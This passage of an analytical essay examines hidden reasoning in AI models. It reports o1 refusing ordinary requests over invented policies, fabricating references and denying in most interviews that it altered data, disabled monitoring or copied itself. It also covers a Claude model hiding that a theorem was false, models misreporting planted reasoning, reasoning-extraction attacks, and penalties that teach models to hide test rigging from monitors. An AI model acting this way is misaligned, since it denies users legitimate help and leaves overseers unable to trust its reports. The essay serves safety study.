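| Reconstructions from answers and summaries, with R1 as helper | 76.0% | 43.7% |
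| The weak helper's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reconstructions from answers and summaries, with the weak helper | 73.2% | 31.6% |

The student scored 71.2% on MATH500 before any of this training, so learning from answers alone made it worse. Measured from that starting point, the reconstructions added 4.8 points rather than 7.6. Most of that gain came from the summaries, since reconstructions made without them brought the student only to 71.8%. But training on the answers with the raw summaries added severely hurt the student's performance.

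DeepSeek-R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, which complicates the claim that the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini. On JEEBench, R1's own reasoning helped the student exactly as much as the reconstructions did, so someone who already had R1 would have gained nothing there by querying OpenAI's model. The runs with the weak helper are better evidence. Training on that helper's own reasoning made the student worse, but training on its reconstructions from GPT-5.4 mini's output made the student better, so GPT-5.4 mini must have contributed something useful. The improvement over the untrained student was small, at 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench. More data might increase it, since going from 10,000 to 15,000 queries with R1 as the helper raised the student's MATH500 score further, to 80.8%.

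Zhang and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether the reconstructions match GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning, though none of this requires a match. They could check the method only on DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning they treated as hidden. With the weak helper, their reconstructions were about 81% as long as R1's real reasoning and scored 53 out of 100 on a measure of shared vocabulary. But two quite different solutions to the same problem will share many words and numbers. An untrained model whose reconstructions were only a sixth as long as the real reasoning still scored 35.

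A student model can learn better from a reconstruction than from the original reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues used R1 both as the helper and as the model to copy, the student scored 74.4% on MATH500 after learning from the reconstructions and 72.2% after learning from R1's real reasoning. They think this is because the real reasoning includes dead ends, while the reconstruction model already has the answer and can take a more direct path to it.

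One of their examples shows how much a reconstruction could differ from the model's real reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini had to find the value of k that makes two vectors parallel, and its short answer set up the equations and got −1/3. The reconstruction is long and chatty, as R1's writing is. It begins "Okay, let's see" and later includes second thoughts about whether there are other possibilities. The hidden reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's models looks more like terse notes, and GPT-5.4 mini's own reasoning may not have included those second thoughts.

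Calling a reconstruction leaked reasoning would therefore be misleading. It can give a competitor some of the benefit of the hidden text without reproducing any of it. It has little value for detecting misbehaviour, because the reconstruction model generates a plausible path to the answer it receives. If a model considered cheating and then wrote an innocent-looking answer, the most likely reconstruction would be innocent too.

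### What the answer leaves out

The user could not tell from o1's one-line refusal why it would not write the study plan, and might have guessed many reasons, including a technical fault. The actual reason was an invented policy that appeared only in the hidden reasoning.

OpenAI found the case with its 2024 deception monitor, which flagged 180 responses. OpenAI defined deception as knowingly giving a user false information or leaving out something so important that the user might form a false belief.

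About half of the flags, 91, were for policies the model had invented. In some of these, the model decided that it wasn't allowed to help with homework and left out the answer on purpose. Another 43 were for information the model had made up when its reasoning suggested it knew it was doing so. This happened mostly when users asked for articles, books or websites and the model had no internet access. In one conversation about detectors, the reasoning suggested that the model knew it could not look up references, but it supplied some anyway. OpenAI searched for the first, a paper on X-ray optics, and could not find it. The other 46 were fairly harmless. In one, the model defined the word a user had asked about, although its reasoning noted that the user might be confused and want a different one.

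OpenAI does not consider the study-plan refusal deception as such, and it found no case where o1 tried to deceive a user for any purpose beyond satisfying the request. This is only partly reassuring, because the monitor may have missed cases. The results also come from testing an early reasoning model on artificial prompts, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 has a more serious example of an answer that leaves something out. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quoted it on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Claude had to prove a complicated theorem and worked out in its reasoning that the theorem could not be true. Its answer offered a plausible-looking proof and left out the most useful idea in the reasoning, that the theorem was false. The transcript comes from a review of the model's behaviour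 during reinforcement learning, where a grader might have rewarded a convincing proof attempt over admitting that no proof existed. We can't tell from one transcript how often this happens.

A model is sometimes right to leave parts of its reasoning out of its answer. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether open models given confidential records about other people could be led to disclose them. Turning on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that disclosed protected information from 55% to 42%. But the information appeared in either the answer or the reasoning in 65% of replies, including about 23% where it appeared only in the reasoning. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely disclosed protected records in its answers, but they appeared in either the answer or the reasoning in half of its replies.

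Longer reasoning seems to widen this gap. Green and colleagues made three models keep thinking by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with words such as "Wait,". When they increased the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy scores for the models' answers rose by almost 10 points on average, meaning the answers disclosed less private data. The share of cases in which the reasoning used private data also rose, by about 12 points, so a leak of the reasoning would have exposed more.

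Telling a model to keep personal data out of its reasoning does not seem to help much. Green and colleagues instructed their models to use placeholders instead of real personal details, and most models did so in fewer than 1% of cases. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* likewise found that instructing models not to repeat personal data while reasoning produced no significant improvement in any of them. For these models, leaving personal data out of the answer protects people only if the reasoning stays hidden.

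## Asking the model to reveal its reasoning

Probing means asking the model for more of its reasoning than the company or the model has already provided in a summary or an answer. The user then has to decide whether to believe the reply.

### What the model can draw on

A model can copy or describe its reasoning only while that reasoning is in its input. The reasoning is always there while the model writes its answer, but whether it is still there one message later depends on the system. OpenAI's guide for programmers describes ordinary conversations in which the model loses its earlier reasoning. But when Panfilov and colleagues tested a range of models in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family could still read reasoning from earlier turns, while other models left it out. Even these models have their past reasoning only if the customer's software sends back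 the encrypted copy. Two apps built on the same model may therefore differ in how much past reasoning the model can read, and their users have no easy way to find out.

Suppose the user asks o1 in her next message why it refused to write her study plan, and the system has dropped the reasoning. The model's input contains her request, the one-line refusal and the new question, but nothing about cheating or doping. The model might reply that it avoids writing application essays, which would be about right, or that her request was too vague, which would be wrong. Either way, it would be inferring a reason from the visible conversation, which she could do herself.

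Even when a model can still see its reasoning, it may not be able to tell where that reasoning came from. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning of open models and let the models continue. One sentence was an instruction to leave Lincoln out of a list. The model treated the instruction as its own decision when it was in the reasoning, but attributed it to the user when the researchers put it in the user's message. When asked about its thoughts, a model seems to read the passage marked as reasoning and describe it, roughly as an outsider with the same text would.

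Even an accurate description gives the user only the content of the reasoning, so Anthropic's doubt about the honesty of reasoning text also applies to the description.

### Refusals, disclosures and inventions

The model may refuse. According to Panfilov and colleagues, companies train their most capable models not to disclose their reasoning, and filters that look for the hidden text in the output may also block a direct attempt. These filters stop accurate copies but let invented reasoning through, so the replies that reach users may be less accurate on average than the ones the model wrote. Users can't learn anything about the reasoning from a refusal, because a model trained to refuse will do so whether it has been working on a geometry problem or planning to rig a test.

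In a similar test in 2024, OpenAI gave o1 a password to keep secret and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. o1 kept the password secret in every test where the trick came in a user's message, and in 96% of tests where it came in a developer's message. When o1 instead had to avoid saying a phrase such as "access granted", the figures fell to 91% and 70%. Hidden reasoning is probably harder to protect than a password, because a model can reveal part of its reasoning in other words, while a password is one short string that the model either writes or doesn't.

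If the model doesn't refuse, it may disclose its reasoning accurately, paraphrase part of it, or make something up. The main experiment by Hao and colleagues shows all of these. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, choosing ones where one item almost always appeared (Einstein, for the scientists). At the start of the model's reasoning, they then planted a reason to leave that item out. In the extreme version, the reason was that the model hated humans and Einstein was human. In the plausible version, it was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

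For the plausible version, an accurate reply would be that the model had wanted to avoid a name associated with pseudo-science. For the extreme version, the researchers quote a reply in which the model admits that its private "think" section, "which you can't see", contained an emotionally charged instruction to avoid Einstein. They count this as a disclosure, but it is closer to a partial paraphrase, because it describes the planted sentence's tone and omits the hatred of humans. The model also called the sentence "a critical error on my part", although the researchers had written it.

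In another reply, the model wrote that it would "break this down honestly" and then explained that Einstein tends to overshadow other scientists, a reason that was not in the planted sentence. A candid tone therefore does not show that a reply is accurate. But the models kept reasoning after the planted sentence, and that later reasoning may have included some of these other reasons, so some replies that the researchers call fabrications may not be fabrications.

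The table shows how often each model kept the expected item in its list and how often it disclosed the planted reason when asked. Each percentage is an average over the 50 requests, each attempted 100 times.

| Model | Kept the item, nothing planted | Kept it, extreme reason | Kept it, plausible reason | Disclosed extreme reason | Disclosed plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
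| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted sentences clearly changed the lists, so the reasoning was affecting the answers. The disclosure rates are harder to interpret because Hao and colleagues asked the follow-up question about every list, including those that still contained the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of lists after a plausible reason, and for those lists the question made no sense. If none of those replies counted as a disclosure, R1 revealed the plausible reason in about 63% of the cases where it had left the item out. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%. The researchers also counted a reply as a disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, which excluded vaguer admissions.

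All three models were much less likely to disclose the extreme reason than the plausible one. This might be an innocent side effect of training models not to write hateful things to users, which could also make them avoid repeating a hateful sentence. Even so, users were less likely to learn about the reasoning they would most want to know.

Hao and colleagues suspect something closer to deception. They compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it gave false explanations with patterns associated with various traits. The activity correlated most strongly with sycophancy (up to 0.56), followed by "evil" (0.44) and dishonesty (0.41). These are the highest values across the 50 topics, though, and a model answering a user's complaint might show signs of sycophancy even when its explanation is true.

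Disclosure also varied by topic. Qwen3-235B revealed the plausible reason in 16% of replies on one topic and 99% on another. A model that explains one answer accurately may therefore still invent a reason for the next.

### Checking a claimed disclosure

If a model prints a long passage and presents it as its hidden reasoning, outsiders have no original to compare it with, so they have to look for indirect evidence of whether the passage is authentic.

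The simplest check is to divide the length of the passage by the number of reasoning tokens on the developer's bill:

share = tokens in the claimed disclosure ÷ reasoning tokens billed

If a response used 1,024 reasoning tokens and the model prints a 200-token passage, the passage is about a fifth as long as the reasoning. It can't be a full copy, but it could be an accurate excerpt or a fair paraphrase.

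El Español's *Un grupo de expertos descifra los últimos modelos de razonamiento* (2026) reports that Panfilov and colleagues relied on this check when they recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that the companies blocked the method after the researchers told them about it. In October 2026, Mascellino's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reported that the security firm Xint had separately obtained raw reasoning from OpenAI's models.

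For each model, Panfilov's group took 120 programming problems and compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the company reported. They counted the recovered text's tokens with the same model that had produced the reasoning, since different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. For most problems, the two counts were close. This is much better evidence than a single match, because a model that was making up its reasoning might write more for a harder problem but would be unlikely to land near the right length repeatedly.

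A passage can match the original's length and still mislead a reader, because a few words can change without affecting the token count. Any tolerance leaves more room for error. With a 5% tolerance, a copy of a 1,000-token original could be missing up to 50 tokens, enough for a sentence or two about cheating. The check also assumes that the company's count is exact. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their text exactly matches the models' private reasoning.

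The reasoning summary is a second source of evidence. The reasoning model doesn't receive the summary, so if its account of its reasoning contains the same steps, it didn't copy them from the summary. But the question and the answer may be enough to predict most of those steps. For example, anyone who knows that a model found a greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm can write out the divisions. Agreement is stronger evidence when it concerns something unpredictable, such as a wrong guess that the model later dropped. It isn't evidence if the writer of the claimed reasoning had access to the summary, as Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction model did.

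Disagreement between a passage and the summary is also hard to interpret. The comparison with recovered reasoning showed that summarizers leave out most of the reasoning and sometimes garble it, so the passage may be more accurate than the summary.

Some passages contain facts that someone can check independently. Raymond (2026), in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, reports that recovered reasoning sometimes still contained secrets that users had removed from the visible part of a conversation before posting it online. If a password is missing from the visible text but its owner recognises it, that is very strong evidence that at least that part of the passage is real. The check requires someone who knows the truth, because a model can easily make up a convincing email address. Even a confirmed secret is little evidence that the rest of the passage is real, and most reasoning, such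 as the working on a geometry problem, contains no facts that can be checked this way.

The most direct test uses open models, because researchers can compare what the model says about its reasoning with the reasoning itself. Hao and colleagues could score 30,000 replies only because they knew what they had planted. They left out closed models, whose reasoning they could not access, so their results show that a model can misreport its own reasoning but not how often ChatGPT or Claude does so. Companies have trained those models to refuse such questions, and may have trained them to be more honest in other ways. The experiment also used planted sentences and short lists, and a model might report differently on a long calculation it wrote itself.

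### What Apollo's interviews say about self-reports

Safety testers, like users, have lacked access to hidden reasoning. Without seeing o1's, Apollo Research had to judge whether the model would scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal that its developers or users did not share. OpenAI's system card describes how Apollo worked around the lack of access.

Apollo gave o1 a task to complete autonomously in a command-line environment and told it to pursue a particular goal strongly. Partway through, o1 found clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could then change its goal, pursue its own goal openly, or pretend to cooperate while still pursuing it. In one scenario, a simple data-processing job, o1 appeared to follow the request but subtly altered the data to serve its own goal in 19% of cases. In other scenarios, it tried to switch off what it took to be a monitoring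 system in 5% of cases and to copy itself over a replacement model in 2%.

Apollo then interviewed o1 about what it had done. o1 denied its actions or explained them falsely 99% of the time when it had altered the data, 98% when it had tried to switch off the monitoring and 100% when it had tried to copy itself. It rarely tried either of the last two, so those percentages may rest on few interviews.

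These interviews are a useful test because they mainly concerned o1's actions, which Apollo could observe and compare with o1's answers. Missing reasoning is also a poor explanation for the denials. Even if the system had dropped o1's earlier reasoning, the commands o1 had run would normally still have been in the conversation.

A denial from o1 was therefore almost worthless as evidence. Suppose that o1 always denied altering the data when it hadn't done so. Before the interview, the chance that it had altered the data was 19%. After a denial, the chance is:

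0.19 × 0.99 ÷ (0.19 × 0.99 + 0.81 × 1) ≈ 0.188

The interview moves the estimate from 19% to 18.8%.

The earlier o1-preview altered the data more often, in 26% of cases, but deceived Apollo about it in only 71% of the interviews that followed. By the same calculation, a denial from o1-preview would lower the chance that it had altered the data from 26% to about 20%. The system card records no deception in the interviews after o1-preview had tried to switch off the monitoring or copy itself. The two models were closely related and released within months of each other, but they differed so much in how far their answers could be trusted that testing one would have been a bad guide to the other.

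Once o1 had schemed in these scenarios, it had a reason to hide what it had done. It schemed more often when told to pursue its goal strongly, but that instruction was not the main cause of the denials. When Apollo only gave o1 a goal, o1 altered the data in just 6% of cases but deceived Apollo about this in 95% of the interviews. Asking a model how it solved a geometry problem gives it no such motive to deceive. The concern there is that the model will make up an account because it no longer has its reasoning or describes it carelessly.

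To learn why o1 had acted as it did, Apollo prompted o1 itself, rather than a separate summarizer, to summarize its reasoning. Apollo's counts of altered data and attempted copying are based on o1's actions, so they would hold even if every summary were wrong. Apollo's inferences about o1's motives are less certain because the summaries were brief, Apollo could not compare them with the original reasoning, and o1 misled Apollo in nearly every interview.

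Admissions are better evidence than denials, since inventing a plan against its developers would not help a model look innocent. They are stronger evidence when they match the record of what the model did. But models sometimes wrongly accept blame, as one did for the sentence about Einstein, and a scenario full of hints about scheming might prompt a model to describe a scheme that had not been part of its reasoning. Apollo recommended that companies monitor the reasoning itself for scheming when they use models for high-stakes work such as automated AI research. Outside testers can do this only if the company gives them access to the reasoning.

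Better training might make self-reports more reliable. Researchers at Anthropic compared ways of making models honest, using models that generate statements they believe to be false. The techniques that worked best involved further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. The researchers define an honest model as one that writes what is true to the best of its knowledge. That might be enough for Apollo's interviews, because o1's own commands showed what it had done. But if the system had already dropped the reasoning, an honest model could tell the user with the study plan only that it can no longer explain why it refused.

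## How developers police probing

A user who probes a model for its hidden chain-of-thought may break the company's rules, whatever the model replies. Companies have enforced such rules since the first reasoning models.

### The warnings of September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and people began trying to expose its hidden reasoning almost at once. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*, they used jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules) and prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model is processing). OpenAI responded with warning emails, which Benj Edwards reported on in Ars Technica. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users Who Probe ChatGPT o1* (2024) summarised his article six days after the release.

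In the emails, OpenAI accused the recipients of trying to circumvent its safeguards and told them to stop. PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* quotes the threat that more violations could mean "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning" (OpenAI's internal name for o1). The threat applied to that one model, not the whole account, though headlines called it a ban.

The only evidence of what triggered the warnings comes from the people who received them. An X user called thebes reported getting one after using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that others thought any question about the model's reasoning was enough. ("Strawberry" was a code name for o1.) Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, received a policy warning in the chat after telling the model not to tell him anything about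 its "reasoning trace".

Goodside's case suggests that OpenAI's system was reacting to the phrase rather than to his request, but one case is weak evidence. The system may also have considered his earlier messages, and a prompt engineer could well have sent some that looked like probing. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who received one of the emails, had a different complaint. He had been jailbreaking the model on purpose, but as safety research.

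These reports all describe warnings. It is not publicly known how many people OpenAI warned, or whether anyone lost access for asking about reasoning.

### What the rules forbid now

The 2024 emails relied on a general rule against circumventing safeguards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), revised on 21 October and effective from 20 November, now specifically forbid attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumventing safeguards.

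The policy does not define protected reasoning, but it limits the ban to certain methods. A user who asks o1 why it refused to write her study plan isn't reverse engineering anything, so she seems to be within the rules. If she wrote an elaborate jailbreak to get the same explanation, she would probably be breaking them, even if the model made the explanation up, because the ban covers attempts.

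OpenAI put this ban in the part of its policy about training other models. There it argues that a model trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models can gain their capabilities without their safeguards. The same part also forbids customers from using OpenAI's models to write training data, score answers or choose examples for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own, even if someone else does the training.

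Broader contract terms also restrict some forms of probing. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users may not try to discover the underlying components of its models, extract output automatically, bypass protective measures or use output to develop competing models. For business customers, OpenAI includes "model extraction or stealing attacks" in its definition of reverse engineering. These customers may still train models that sort or classify data, provided they don't share those models, and may customise OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also forbid developing competing models and extracting or replicating any component of the service. Lawyers could dispute whether a passage of reasoning counts as a component, but OpenAI's new clause avoids that dispute by naming reasoning explicitly.

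A company usually begins enforcement with a warning. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a notice that gives the user a chance to change course. Common reasons for a warning include trying to bypass safety systems and "excessive or abnormal usage patterns". OpenAI does not list probing for reasoning separately, but it could count as trying to bypass safety systems. Continued violations can lead to permanent deactivation, and users can appeal.

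Businesses get somewhat more protection. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to notify a business before suspending its service, and to keep the suspension narrow. If someone using the business's account commits the violation, OpenAI can ask the business to suspend that person and can step in itself if the business doesn't act. A shop could therefore end up policing customers who probe its chatbot.

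### Detecting organised extraction

Warnings and bans matter much less to a rival with thousands of accounts than to someone who has one and wants to keep it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that resold access and ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using such networks to copy Claude's abilities. It counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. A small business with an ordinary product could reach that number, so checking accounts one by one would miss most of the activity.

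The content of a single request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic gives an approximate example of a prompt used by networks of coordinated accounts, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest customers might write that, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also looks for shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and has built classifiers (programs that sort requests into types) to detect prompts that elicit reasoning for use as training data.

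Some of these prompts do not cause leakage. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Claude would then compose new reasoning to fit the answer, much as Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction model did, and its original reasoning could stay hidden. Moonshot came closer to probing in a later phase, when it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's own reasoning traces.

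Anthropic does not say how many of the 16 million exchanges concerned reasoning. MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million of them, targeted coding and tool use. The attributions rest largely on account data that outsiders can't check. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign aimed more directly at hidden reasoning, which used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini output its full reasoning instead of a summary. One instruction told Gemini to keep its thinking in the main language of the user's message. Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. But a Portuguese speaker who wanted to follow the reasoning might write the same instruction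 once. Google recognised the attack as it was happening and says it "lowered the risk", which is a weaker claim than having blocked every attempt.

A company that suspects extraction can disable the accounts involved, as Google (2026) did, or take legal action. It can also make its output less useful for training. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that can worsen a student model's performance, and Anthropic is developing safeguards with a similar purpose. Neither company explains how these defences work. If they altered the text of answers, a wrongly suspected customer might receive worse answers and never learn why. Anthropic says it aims to avoid harming legitimate customers, but it gives no test results.

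### Refusals, filters and the limit they share

None of this stops a model from printing its reasoning for any user who asks. Companies try to prevent that by training the model to refuse, filtering its output and displaying less.

In refusal training, a company typically gives the model many requests for its hidden reasoning and has a grader reward the replies that decline. It is hard to decide which replies to reward. If the user asks o1 about her study plan, the helpful reply is that o1 believed universities forbid such help, which discloses part of its hidden reasoning. Penalising that reply would teach the model to be evasive about its decisions, but rewarding every explanation might teach it to recite whole passages of its reasoning.

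Because the company has the original reasoning, an output filter outside the model can compare each reply with it and block close matches. But the filter can't block every overlap, because OpenAI wants useful ideas from the reasoning to appear in the answer, and the steps of a geometry proof may be nearly the same in both. A filter strict enough to catch paraphrases would therefore block some good answers. The filter also has to examine some text before the user sees any, which can delay a reply that would otherwise appear word by word.

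Showing users a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, changes only what they see. The model still needs its reasoning while it writes the answer, and if it can copy a number such as 21 from the reasoning into the answer, it can in principle copy a whole sentence. Training can make such copying unlikely, but it cannot remove the ability without also damaging the model's ability to use its reasoning.

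Encryption stops customers from reading the copy of the reasoning they hold, but it doesn't remove this limit, because the company has to decrypt that copy before the model can use it. In 2026, researchers recovered reasoning by exploiting particular weaknesses. The companies have since blocked those methods, but the model will still need a readable copy after each repair. Dropping the reasoning once the answer is complete reduces the exposure, but the model then can't build on it in later messages.

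A low rate of disclosure also means less when there are many attempts. If each attempt has probability p of revealing a passage, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the chance p that an attempt succeeds is 1 in 10,000, and someone makes 100,000 attempts, about as many as in the campaign against Gemini. If the attempts are independent, at least one success is almost certain, but the expected number is only 10. Ten passages of hidden reasoning would be nearly worthless for training a rival model, though a single one could expose a dangerous recipe or a private instruction. Real attempts are not independent, because a person who finds a prompt that works can reuse it, so the company has a reason to watch for repetition even if its model refuses almost every time.

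### Which measure serves which aim

Companies hide reasoning to prevent distillation, withhold harmful content, protect private data and keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. The measures against probing serve some of these aims better than others. The judgements in the table are based on how each measure works, because the companies have published little about how well the measures perform.

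| Measure | Preventing distillation | Withholding harmful content | Protecting private data | Keeping reasoning useful for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, warnings and bans | Deters firms that fear lawsuits | Little help after one disclosure | Little help after one disclosure | Leaves the model unchanged |
| Detecting coordinated accounts | Strong | Weak | Weak | Leaves the model unchanged |
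| Refusal training | Makes copying slower and dearer | Useful but fallible | Useful but fallible | Possible harm |
| Output filters | Block close copies | Useful if they also check content | Useful if they also check content | Harmless unless their results affect training |
| Summaries or no display | Partial | Strong if the summarizer filters well | Strong if the summarizer filters well | Reduces the motive to tidy up the reasoning |

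Distillation requires many outputs, so a single passage obtained by one curious user is almost useless to a competitor. Measures that detect high-volume querying are therefore best suited to preventing distillation. They also catch a competitor who asks for newly composed reasoning, which might get past a filter that compares the reply with the hidden original. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, since Zhang's group got some benefit from answers and summaries alone.

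A user seeking harmful content needs to succeed only once. If a model prints some of the chemistry it considered before refusing a question about explosives, banning the user the next day doesn't undo the disclosure. A filter that checks for dangerous content would help more than one that checks only for copied reasoning, and it would let a harmless geometry proof through. Withholding harmful content therefore doesn't justify treating every question about reasoning as suspicious.

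Whether disclosing private data does harm depends on who reads it. The shop's secret 10% limit on discounts must be kept from the customer who is chatting. A user's password needs protection from other people, who could see it if she posts her work session online. Refusal training might keep the shop's limit from the customer. Protecting the password depends more on the company keeping the encrypted copy secure and on users knowing what they are publishing.

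Banning a user helps OpenAI monitor the model's reasoning only indirectly, by helping to keep that reasoning hidden and so reducing the motive to tidy it up. Terms of use, account bans and traffic analysis do this without changing the model. Refusal training protects best against direct requests, but it changes the model that writes the reasoning and so could make that reasoning harder to monitor.

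### Objections to the policing

One complaint is that companies will accuse innocent people. Real probing is presumably rare, so even an accurate classifier will wrongly flag many requests. In an invented example, 100 of every million requests are real attempts to extract reasoning, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 innocent requests and 90 real attempts, so roughly 92% of its flags would be mistakes. This is why a company should not punish someone over a single prompt.

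A warning may frighten someone into dropping a harmless question. OpenAI would presumably answer that a warning does little harm and that users can appeal, but appealing is hard for someone who doesn't know which words caused the warning. Anthropic's approach of looking for patterns across many accounts should also reduce mistakes, though neither company gives a false-alarm rate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, points out that monitoring individual queries also directly affects users' privacy.

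Figueroa's complaint about safety research has become more pressing since 2024. OpenAI forbids using its services for "unsolicited safety testing", but it allows research and evaluation within its rules and may grant exceptions to particular partners for a particular use. Google Threat Intelligence Group names both researchers and private companies as sources of the extraction attempts it disrupted.

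Developers have a reasonable case for vetting researchers, because anyone can claim to be one and a blanket exemption for research would be easy to abuse. Google reports that APT31, a hacking group it places in China, claimed to be a security researcher when it used Gemini to plan attacks on American targets. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts often came in through programmes for security researchers, students and start-ups, so it tightened the checks on all three.

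But an approval system lets a company choose who examines it. OpenAI's new clause would probably forbid work like that of Panfilov and colleagues, who had to recover hidden reasoning to check the summaries, unless OpenAI approved it first. Their work also let the companies fix a weakness, as security research should. A clear promise not to punish good-faith testers who report their findings would protect such work better than exceptions negotiated case by case.

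Simon Willison objected on behalf of programmers who build on these models. When he runs a complicated prompt, he wants to know how the model handled it, and he saw hiding that information as a step backwards. If o1 had refused the study plan in a developer's own app, seeing the invented rule might have let her fix the problem by adding a line to her instructions.

The usual replies to Willison, that she can request a summary and that raw reasoning may not be a faithful record anyway, are true but don't fully answer her. A summary can leave out the sentence she needs, and an imperfect record is still useful for finding a bug because she could try a fix suggested by the reasoning and see whether it works. OpenAI can fairly answer that her needs don't outweigh the risk of distillation, but that is a commercial trade-off, and it leaves programmers with less information for debugging.

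Panfilov and colleagues' case for publishing the full reasoning goes further, because public oversight also concerns people who may never use the model. Ansari lists monitoring reasoning among the mechanisms that could help verify how AI systems behave in use, although a second rater judged it one step less ready than he did on a four-point scale. He also treats companies that develop and run AI systems as possible adversaries, alongside users who probe them. Rules against probing protect a company from its users but don't help users or regulators who have reason to doubt the company. The company's own monitors can't settle that doubt, because the company decides which findings to publish.

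Letting approved outsiders read the raw reasoning would meet part of this need without giving competitors training data. Far fewer people would read it than if it were published in full, and their access would depend on the company's goodwill unless a law required it. But full publication would again tempt the company to train the reasoning to look presentable.

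## How penalising the answer can change the reasoning

Penalising something in a model's answer can also make it rarer in the model's hidden reasoning, even if the developer never grades the reasoning. Marks and colleagues (2025) named this effect feedback spillover in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on early experiments.

Developers may penalise answers in this way to discourage bad behaviour, as well as to stop leakage. For example, suppose a coding model can rig its tests instead of fixing the software. One grader runs the tests, and a second reads the model's explanation, but not its reasoning, and lowers the score if the explanation mentions rigging. The model can avoid this penalty by not rigging the tests, but it can avoid it just as well by rigging them and leaving that out of the explanation. A monitor that reads the reasoning might still catch the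 model, unless the reasoning no longer mentions the rigging either.

### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

The simplest training method to analyse is REINFORCE, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) credits to a 1992 paper by Williams. Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and y the answer, including any code the model submits with it. The model writes z first and then y, so the probability of the whole attempt is p(z | x) × p(y | x, z). The developer wants to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to raise the average reward:

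J = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) × R(y)

The sum covers every possible combination of reasoning and answer, and the reward R(y) depends on the answer alone. The gradient of J, written ∇J, gives the direction in which to change the weights. The gradient of a probability p is p × ∇ log p, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so:

∇J = average over attempts of R(y) × [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)]

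*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for models that earn 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each attempt, the training software moves the weights a small step along the bracketed direction, in proportion to the score. The first term in the brackets makes the attempt's reasoning more likely, and the second makes its answer more likely given that reasoning.

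The score multiplies both terms, and it has to if the model is to learn to reason from grades on its answers. A model that gets a geometry problem right should become more likely to use the reasoning that led there, even though the grader saw only the result. But blame travels the same way as credit. Write the reward as a task reward T(y) minus a penalty C(y) for revealing something unwanted. The reasoning's part of the update is then:

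[T(y) − C(y)] × ∇ log p(z | x)

The penalty on the answer also multiplies the reasoning's gradient, even though the grader never read the reasoning. Marks and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover, because the answer is conditional on the reasoning before it.

Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that below-average attempts become less likely. They also tend to use methods newer than REINFORCE, such as GRPO and PPO, which make training more stable and efficient. In their usual form, these methods still let the score for the answer affect the reasoning.

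### When silence pays

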